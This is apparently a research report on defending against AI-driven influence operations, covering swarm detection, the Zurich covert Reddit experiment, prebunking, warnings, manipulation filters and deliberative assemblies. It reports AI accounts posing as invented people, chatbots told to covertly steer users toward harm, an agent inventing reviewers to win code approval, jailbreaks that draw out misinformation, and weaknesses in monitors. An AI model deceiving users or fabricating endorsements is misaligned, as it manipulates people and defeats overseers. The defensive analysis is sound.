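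The accounts would still have to push opinion in the same direction. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor live traffic continuously for clusters of accounts whose messages converge on the same position, with public audits of the results. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, also recommends looking for coordination before judging content. But a real protest movement can also appear within days and repeat the same demands. Schroeder and colleagues accept this, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate such movements. They say they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover rather than prevent it altogether.

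Most of their other proposals follow from that aim. Researchers would release simulated swarms into artificial social networks to find out which ones the detectors miss. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from likely swarm accounts. An "AI Influence Observatory", run by universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread and publish audited figures on bot traffic, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement numbers that bring in revenue.

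One proposal is to have openly labelled AI agents reply to a swarm with accurate information. The paper describes this as especially dangerous because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics, and would allow them only under independent oversight. Nobody has tried any of these measures on a real swarm.

There may not yet be a real swarm of AI agents on which to test detection methods. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in October 2026 that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of capability. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a set of distinct AI-written personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Russian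 and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed the same month belong to the first two levels.

The paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come before autonomous swarms, because people supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility. It also cites experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of a given persona. But writing messages is only part of a campaign, and the experiments did not use the models in a real one.

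### The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers ran the closest thing to a field test of covert AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content. The moderators' statement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), says the AI claimed identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

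The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced the replies. For each post, AI wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge compared them in a knockout tournament. The researchers posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, another model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the profiling instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, so the system was not autonomous.

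The team tried to run 34 accounts. According to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks. The other 13 made about 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averaged 7,000. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, but the archive they later released contains 1,532.

Reddit quickly caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), as a spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But those accounts evidently didn't lead the company to the other 13, and its chief legal officer said Reddit had not known about the experiment while it was running. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that nobody has explained why those 13 weren't caught.

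One likely reason is that they seldom appeared together. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that the 1,532 comments in the released archive were spread over 1,515 threads. When accounts never support each other, investigators have few signs of coordination to notice.

Readers did no better than the software. The draft claims that no user ever raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The experiment became known only because the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action. The university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a Cornell researcher who asked whether the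 forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

The AI comments looked more regular as a group than they did individually. Half were between 200 and 256 words long. About three-quarters cited an outside source such as a law or a study, and almost two-thirds claimed personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments disagreed more and appealed to authority more often than human counter-arguments on the same forum. Patterns like these might help a platform find accounts that use the same model, even when they don't post the same text. But Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which comments were AI-written. Picking them out of four months of human conversation would be much harder, and an operator could tell the model to vary the length and style of its comments.

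### What the experiment says about persuasion

On r/changemyview, someone who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta". The draft reports that deltas went to 18% of personalised AI comments, 17% of AI comments written without personal data, 9% of comments from a model trained on the forum's successful comments, and 3% of human comments.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not assign posts at random to humans and AI. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and usually send their first attempt, not the best of 16. The researchers also discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who remained unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, discarding those posts would have raised AI's success rate.

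The overall totals are less impressive. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That is still above the human figure, although comments were counted differently for the two rates.

People also lose nothing by giving a delta, and nobody asked those who gave one whether they still held the new view a month later. The results can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented lives, because 43% of the comments in the archive claimed a false identity or experience to gain credibility. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed in a busy forum than of how much they change minds. It does agree with the controlled experiments that personal data added little.

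### Why most flagged accounts could be human

A platform that can't find networks through shared behaviour might instead test each account for signs of AI. Suppose the platform has 100 million accounts, 0.1% of them run by AI, and its detector catches 95% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are run by AI. A detector that flags 95% of the AI-run accounts and 1% of the human ones would flag 95,000 AI-run accounts and 999,000 human ones. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be AI-run, so banning them all would remove more than ten people for every AI account.

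To make even half of its flags correct, the platform would need to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%. It could instead run a second test on the flagged accounts. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90,000 AI-run accounts and 10,000 human ones would remain flagged, so 90% of the flags would be correct. In practice the errors would overlap. For example, both tests could flag a person who writes formally in a second language.

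The detector's flags would be much more reliable during a flood of fake accounts. If 5% of accounts were AI-run, 83% of its flags would be correct. So the same detector may work well against a large attack and badly against a small one, even if the accounts behave the same way in both. A platform can limit the harm from false flags by investigating flagged accounts, or asking them for more evidence, before banning any.

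Even correctly flagging AI use would not prove manipulation, because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, someone might openly use AI to take part in politics in a foreign language or with little free time.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask for proof of personhood, which shows that a real human holds an account and, in stronger versions, that they hold only one. An issuer, such as a government or a company that scans people's eyes, checks that an applicant is a person who has not applied before, then puts a credential on their phone. When they join a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website also receives a code, which would be the same if the person tried to register again, so it can refuse a second account. Other websites receive different codes, which stops them from linking the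 person's accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues favour accounts that are verified but anonymous, which a dissident could in principle use without giving the platform a name. They warn that requiring everyone to post under their legal identity would endanger activists and whistleblowers.

Privacy is still a problem because the issuer has to know whom it has already served. That requires a record of identity documents or biometric data, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Millions of people online also have no identity document. Requiring verification to take part in public debate would exclude them as well as bots.

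Weak identity checks can be worse than none. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity. The operator of a swarm could also buy these ticks to make fake accounts look verified.

Proof of personhood also shows only that a person obtained the credential, not who writes the posts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that someone can hijack a verified account, and suggest that platforms repeat the check periodically. Repeating it wouldn't help if the account's owner were cooperating with the operation. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a form of "cyborg" propaganda in which real people, from influencers to apparently ordinary citizens, pass on AI-written messages under their own names, so every account in such a campaign could pass a personhood test.

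Renting 10,000 people's accounts at an assumed $20 a month each would cost $200,000 a month, several times the computing cost of a million AI conversations. With that many owners involved, investigators would also have many chances to find someone willing to talk. Renting three accounts would cost $60 a month, and their owners might not know what they were helping with, just as the Russian think tank's researchers didn't know who employed them.

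### What AI companies can see

A social media platform sees an operation's accounts and posts, while a company like OpenAI may see the instructions behind them because operators type their plans into its chatbot. Analyzing the Russian think tank's website, for example, could not have revealed its operators' internal reports. The two kinds of company can also check each other's findings. An AI company can see that a customer asked for a thousand comments, and a platform can see whether anybody read them.

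These investigators matter partly because models often comply with requests for misinformation. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested eight models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 produced misinformation for 5.75% of the prompts, GPT-5 for 17% and DeepSeek-R1 for 74.25%. An open model whose safety training had been deliberately removed scored highest, at 80%, only slightly above some models that still had their safeguards. All eight have newer competitors, so the exact scores are a poor guide to today's products. When a model on a company's own servers does comply, the company can still notice the pattern of requests and close the account.

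An AI company can't see an operator's requests or close their account if the operator downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers. Operators can also divide the work, using a commercial model for harmless translation and a private one for anything that might attract attention. Published cases therefore overrepresent operators who relied on commercial chatbots, and a fall in the number of cases could mean that operators had moved to private models.

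A misaligned AI agent running on its developer's servers leaves a record with the developer, although the record may not cover work that the agent passes to an open model elsewhere.

### Cuts in the United States and duties in the EU

The US government has closed or paused much of its work on foreign influence operations. The Atlantic Council's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation*, a 2025 opinion piece, lists the end of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a pause in election-related disinformation monitoring at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what remained of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda.

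Rubio said the centre had harmed free speech by policing debate among Americans. The Atlantic Council article partly agrees, because some of the centre's grants went to an organisation that labelled right-leaning American outlets as sources of disinformation. It argues that the government could have dropped such work and still watched for foreign campaigns.

These closures probably hurt attribution more than detection. A platform can see on its own that forty accounts share a phone, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whose phone it is. The loss is smaller for defense against an AI system with no government behind it, because tips about Russian or Iranian staff would have been of little use there.

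In January 2025, Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and narrowed its automated searches for rule-breaking posts to illegal content and severe violations. The announcement mainly concerned what users may say, though people often cite it as a retreat from fighting influence operations. Meta kept its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and that May it reported removing networks from China, Iran and Romania.

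The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The yearly assessment must cover fake accounts and automated manipulation. Independent auditors check compliance, approved researchers can request data, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to prevent manipulation of its service.

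The law doesn't distinguish between manipulation by governments, companies and AI systems, so these duties would cover a misaligned AI that ran fake accounts on a large platform. But a volunteer software project or a local newspaper's comment section is far below the threshold.

### Three personas on a small site

The more accounts an operation runs, the more chances investigators have to connect them. A network of *n* accounts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a revealing detail, such as a reused phone number. A network of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so investigators could expect to find about 500 links. With 50 accounts, they could expect about one. Three accounts form only three pairs, so the chance of finding any link is about 0.3%.

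An AI system trying to shift national opinion through fake accounts would therefore face much the same difficulty as a troll farm. It might write better and run around the clock, but it would still need thousands of registrations and connections. An agent seeking one approval from one maintainer would need far fewer accounts. The agent in AISI's test needed only a few invented reviewers, and on many platforms three accounts that agree with each other would look like an ordinary conversation.

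People have already used this method successfully. An account called Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts, apparently fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into systems that used it. An engineer named Andres Freund discovered this because logins took about half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the accounts, and no integrity team had found them.

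Small sites have the advantage of fewer accounts to search. If a project had 2,000 accounts and three were fake, the detector from the earlier example would flag about 23 accounts, and a volunteer could check each one in an afternoon. But the detector would need data on devices and connections that the volunteers who run a project usually can't see. The company that hosts the project may hold this data, so it could warn a maintainer when several reviewers of the same change had joined recently or connected from the same place. An agent willing to wait could defeat the check on joining dates, as Jia Tan would have.

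Integrity teams would have even less to find if a commercial assistant tried to influence its own users, because the conversations would never appear on a social media platform.

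## Media literacy, prebunking and warnings

In a private conversation with an AI assistant, the user may be the only person who can notice manipulation. Schools, psychologists and technology companies have tried to prepare people to notice it by teaching them to check where a claim comes from, prebunking manipulation techniques, and warning them at the moment of exposure. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns false news written by people, and the main trials against a persuasive AI appeared only in 2026.

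### Scepticism and discernment

Suppose people believe 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones before a lesson, and 50% and 30% afterwards. The lesson would look successful in a trial that measured only belief in false claims. But the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones is still 20 percentage points, so people have become more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart.

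Scepticism also leads people to reject true claims, and how many they reject depends on how common false claims are. The last column of this table gives the number of mistakes people would make about 100 claims if 90 were true, counting both true claims rejected and false claims believed.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Discernment | Mistakes per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
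| Before the lesson | 60% | 40% | 20 pp | 40 |
| More sceptical | 50% | 30% | 20 pp | 48 |
| More discerning | 60% | 30% | 30 pp | 39 |

People already tend to err on the sceptical side when judging news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants could usually tell true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Media literacy lessons that only add doubt would make people more likely to reject true news, which is already their more common mistake.

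### Teaching people to check sources

Professional fact-checkers usually judge an unfamiliar website by opening a new tab and looking up what others say about whoever runs it, rather than by reading the site closely. Educators call this habit lateral reading. It would have worked well against the International Burke Institute and its copied articles.

Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested lateral reading in American high schools. Teachers gave 271 students six 50-minute lessons, and the students improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a less expensive approach, a short list of tips such as looking at who published a story. The tips helped Americans and well-educated Indians online tell mainstream news from false news, but not people in a largely rural part of northern India.

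Finland is the best-known example of a national media literacy programme. Since 2016 its curriculum has included "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and judge many kinds of text and media, across school subjects. Finland has repeatedly come first in the Media Literacy Index, which the Open Society Institute in Sofia calculates from measures such as press freedom, school test results and trust in other people. These might help a country resist disinformation, but they don't show what the lessons achieved. Every Finnish school follows the curriculum, so there is no comparable group of untaught pupils.

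*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar et al., 2025) provides better evidence that schools can teach discernment. It reports a trial with 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Those who took a four-month course on health misinformation became better at telling true claims from false ones. The improvement was still there four months later and extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. The students' parents also improved. The course took far more time than a list of tips, which may be why it did more.

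### Prebunking a technique

Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, whoever uses them. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds each on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and gives a harmless, funny example. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the underlying theory in 1961. He suggested that practice against a weak argument should prepare people for a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

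Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. The average person who saw the video does better than about 58% of those who didn't if *d* is 0.2, and better than about 69% if it is 0.5.

In six experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the technique in invented social media posts (*d* between 0.28 and 0.68). The effects on judging which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.44) and which to share (0.10 to 0.34) were smaller. For comparison, Roozenbeek and colleagues give 0.20 as the effect of source-checking tips on spotting false headlines.

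The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts and asked some viewers a single question within a day. Viewers were better than a matched group at naming the technique in a headline, but by at most 4.5 percentage points. This was just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

Even that question prompted viewers to look for a manipulation technique, and they get no such prompt in everyday browsing. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people the video on emotional language partway through a simulated feed and recorded what they read, liked and shared. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed contained nothing but invented posts designed to test that one technique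 (*d* = 0.16). It had almost no effect when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts with other kinds of manipulation.

The result with real tweets is less discouraging than it looks, because an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative and viewers may have been right to share it. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) describes another simulation with more encouraging results. It used real misinformation posts with 2,430 people in the UK and found that prebunking reduced engagement more than tags marking posts as false, though both reduced it.

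### Does prebunking improve discernment?

Researchers disagree about whether prebunking games help players tell true news from false or only make them more sceptical. The dispute is mostly over *Bad News*, a game in which players learn six misinformation techniques by using them to build a following. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier experiments on such games and concluded that players had become more likely to call any item false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reported the same pattern in new data, with players becoming more sceptical but improving little, if at all, at telling true items from false ones.

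Supporters of prebunking replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. However, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, the 33 experiments were the supporters' own. Two of the researchers had also worked on the YouTube videos. With so many participants, the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but a large sample doesn't correct for choices that all the experiments share, such as which true and false items to show.

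An earlier review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), put the average improvement in discernment at *d* = 0.20 and found no significant effect on intention to share misinformation. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues suggest why results vary. In five studies with 7,286 people, learning about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but improved their judgement of what was true only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

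Prebunking loses some of its effect as people forget what they learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text that prepared readers for the false claim that scientists disagree about the human causes of climate change had an effect of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The game *Bad News* had an initial effect of 0.78, but after nine days its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Videos could remain effective for a month. People's memory of the lesson was a better predictor of how well its effect lasted than their motivation to resist misinformation. Rereading the climate text after eight days strengthened memory, and the effect at 29 days was 0.48, though this was not a statistically clear improvement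 on reading it once.

### When the persuader is polite and mostly accurate

AI persuades best with facts and evidence, and people hardly notice when its claims are wrong, so it can persuade them with little use of the techniques in the five videos. Someone who has learned that manipulators use angry language and scapegoats might even find a calm reply with plenty of evidence reassuring.

An AI system can also respond to resistance. An advert stays the same when a viewer spots a false choice in it, but a chatbot whose user points one out can apologise, concede the point and continue with a better argument. The user may trust the chatbot more as a result.

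Source-checking may reveal little when the source is an AI assistant that someone has used for years, because looking up the company behind it may only confirm that the company is well known. The user can still check individual claims elsewhere, which would catch inventions but not a one-sided selection of true facts. A web search may not lead to an independent source, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above many results.

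Lessons about AI itself might transfer better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need direct experience of how AI fails, not only facts about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game based on a similar idea. Players acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that human raters would prefer. They saw how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

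All 274 participants then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended particular hotels. Players had 42% lower odds of complying than the control group. If half of the control group had complied, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4% to 65% lower odds.

The game reduced compliance with both the charity's request and the dubious one, which could mean that players had become warier of any AI that made a request. Fan and colleagues see a sign that players who did pay could tell the requests apart: they gave more to the charity than payers in the control group did, and less to the AI that offered no cause. But this is weak evidence, because the groups were small and included only people who had already decided to pay.

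### Warning people about persuasion

A warning given just before a conversation takes seconds to read, and people don't have to remember it for weeks. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's political views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

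In absolute terms the protection was modest, about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far. Some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, which made no clear difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

The content of the warning still matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points when they saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI, which nearly everyone had already realised. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, the shift was 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions argued back more and stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

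A campaign can disclose its chatbot's instructions, and a law could require it to. But a misaligned AI's aim wouldn't appear in its instructions, and its developer might not know of it. Accurately disclosing harmless instructions could then mislead users. The general warning is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the AI's aim.

Neither experiment shows whether warnings made people more discerning, because every chatbot was trying to persuade and resisting it always counted as success. Chatbots can also talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning might weaken that effect just as much. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this. A warning on every AI conversation would mostly appear on honest ones, and people would probably soon stop reading it.

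### Showing the tactics as the model uses them

One alternative is to warn people only when manipulation occurs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of an interface called DISARM, which points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The 488 American participants first rated how true they thought several statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose a related topic they were fairly unsure about and asked an AI for advice. The AI, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them covertly towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

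Half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the AI's third reply warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, replies that used a manipulative tactic carried a tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting the reader and described the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used across the whole conversation.

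People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The DISARM group also trusted the AI's intentions much less. Their stated intention to follow its advice fell by a smaller amount, and the experiment didn't measure what they did afterwards. Many stayed cooperative, with about 40% of their messages showing no resistance and fewer than 5% challenging the AI's motives.

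The result depends on information that no real user would have, because the researchers instructed the AI to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. They also tried having another model identify the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, that model's agreement with two human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on what manipulation looks like in a sentence.

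The experiment also had no group that saw the same tags on an honest adviser's replies, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from understanding the tactics and how much from distrusting any tagged reply. If it was mostly distrust, tags mistakenly placed on good advice would turn people against it just as effectively.

### Personal AI filters

A personal AI filter is a separate model that reads a user's conversation with an AI system and warns the user about manipulation. It has to work from the text, without access to the other model's plans. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built one as a browser tool with an animated dog. The tool looks for five patterns, including flattery, favouring a brand, and slipping in content the user didn't ask for.

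They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used these patterns. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations. When the dog warned them as the pattern occurred, they followed 53.7%. A version that also made them write a response did no better, and explaining the patterns beforehand, as in prebunking, had no significant effect. With about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to reliably detect a small benefit from either.

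The warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Across groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. People flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time, yet those replies had the highest compliance, at 77%. A trial that measured only whether people could recognise manipulation would have missed the tool's main benefit.

One objection to filters is that they move the user's trust from one AI to another, which may have the same fault. *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (2026), an opinion piece by former CIA officer Anthony Vinci, recommends a similar safeguard, in which people who use Claude check its answers against ChatGPT, and vice versa. Vinci's main example is Portal Kombat, a Russia-backed network that published more than 3.6 million stories in 2024, according to NewsGuard, in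 an apparent attempt to influence the answers that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini give. Models that have learned from the same planted stories may agree with each other and be wrong, so comparing their answers might not reveal the error.

If two assistants each gave slanted answers to 5% of questions and their faults were independent, both would be slanted on only 0.25% of questions. If half of each one's slanted answers came from the same planted websites, both would be slanted on more than 2.5%, over ten times as many. A filter from another company, trained on different data, would share fewer faults, but most companies train their models on much of the same internet, and some train them on other models' output.

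Vinci also suggests asking a chatbot questions whose answers one already knows. This can reveal an inaccurate model but would miss one that answered checkable questions correctly and was slanted only on questions of judgement, where the user had no known answer for comparison.

Filters can also wrongly flag honest replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor led people away from accurate information. A filter that wrongly flagged just 2% of honest replies would give someone who read 50 of them a day an average of one false alarm a day. A filter with a narrower task might be more trustworthy. For instance, it could check whether a cited document exists and contains the quoted sentence, and the user could verify the result by opening the document.

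### Procedures for gatekeepers

Employees who approve payments or access could take the same lessons as everyone else, but such training has worked poorly in workplaces. Over eight months, researchers at the University of California San Diego sent more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system ten simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) reports that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

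Procedures can protect people who have already been fooled. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began to require physical security keys for logging in. This is the company's own account, not a controlled trial, but the method should work because a key responds only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake login page still can't use the key there.

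Employees can check a request from a person by confirming it through a second channel. When a message asks for a payment, for example, the employee calls the supposed sender on the number in the company directory, never one given in the message, and asks whether they made the request. If nobody confirms it, the employee doesn't pay, however convincing the message was.

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and transferred about $25 million. His suspicion was correct, but the call seemed to disprove it. The fraudsters had arranged the call, so it could not independently confirm the request. A call to the officer's usual number would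 probably have exposed the fraud.

The rule has to apply to every large request, including those that seem genuine, because a good persuader will avoid looking suspicious. Confirming every large request is slow, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to waive the procedure.

A similar rule might have helped against the agent in AISI's test, which invented reviewers to vouch for its code. A software project could count a review only if it came from someone the maintainers had already confirmed through another contact. The invented reviews would then not have counted. But open-source projects rely on help from strangers, and a patient newcomer could earn the maintainers' trust through legitimate work before abusing it, as Jia Tan did with xz Utils.

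Second-channel confirmation also works only if the attacker doesn't control the second channel. A fraudster abroad usually doesn't, but an AI agent that already handles a company's email, calendar and phone calls might. In that case, the confirmation may have to take place in person or on a system the agent can't reach.

Confirming who sent a request also doesn't show that the request is a good idea. If an AI assistant has spent a week persuading a finance director that a payment is necessary, the director will sincerely confirm it when someone calls to check.

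## Deliberative institutions: assemblies, review bodies and cross-group rating

The finance director might have dropped the payment if colleagues had heard the assistant's case and argued against it before anyone decided. Deliberative institutions require that argument before a decision. A citizens' assembly brings together about a hundred people for several weekends, while a review panel might need three people and an afternoon. Community Notes, the system that attaches corrections to posts on X, skips the discussion but requires that people who usually disagree with each other find a correction helpful before it appears.

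### What a manipulator would have to get past

In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and recommend what to do. Because of the lottery, an attacker can't know in advance whom to cultivate. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members from an electorate of about 3.3 million. A foreign state that had secretly persuaded 1% of voters to take its side, roughly 33,000 people, could have expected about one of them to get a seat.

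The lottery offers no such protection against an AI assistant that much of the country already uses. If half of all adults use the same assistant, about half the members will too, and they may have been using it for years.

Organisers also meet the members in person, so nobody can fill seats with fake personas. Witnesses from several sides give evidence, so if one presents only the true facts that suit their side, someone else in the room may know what was left out. Members have time to check surprising claims, and a false deadline is less likely to rush them. They discuss the evidence together, so a persuader who tells each of them a different story risks exposure. The assembly publishes its reasons, so outsiders can later see which claims the decision depended on.

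These protections work best while members are together. Between weekend meetings, members are at home, where anyone who knows their names can write to them and where they can ask a chatbot what to think of the last session.

### Ireland and America in One Room

The Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question recommended allowing it for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Thirteen months later, 66% of referendum voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. An earlier Irish body of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair had recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. These results show that voters can still support an assembly's conclusions after a national campaign, but they don't show how far the discussions changed members' minds.

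Deliberative polling, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures this by surveying people before and after they deliberate. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up one such poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 randomly selected registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, where they discussed five policy areas in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. An advisory committee with a range of opinions had checked the briefing materials for balance. A control group of 844 people only answered the surveys.

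Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and the weekend brought their average positions closer on 20 of them. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly moved. Ten months later the participants had largely returned to their old views, and the remaining difference from the control group was too small to count as a lasting effect.

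Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading doesn't matter for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think just after hearing the arguments. But a manipulator, too, would only need members to stay persuaded until they voted.

A year after the event, however, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to greater political engagement among people who had deliberated. If they are right, one weekend of balanced deliberation had a large effect on how people meant to vote, and a weekend with slanted briefings might too.

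### Few trials included a manipulator

Neither the Irish assemblies nor America in One Room tested what would happen if someone tried to rig the outcome. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* observes that researchers have mostly neglected this threat. The study used interviews to examine a permanent assembly of randomly chosen residents in the German-speaking part of Belgium. It found that the assembly's complex procedures left considerable room for powerful groups to steer it, and that scant media coverage made the steering harder to notice. Dividing power between separate bodies was an important protection.

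Selecting assembly members by lottery still depends on the people who run it. In 2018 the Irish assembly disclosed that a polling company's recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts. They joined after the abortion votes, and nobody suggested a plot, but an attacker could have used the same weakness.

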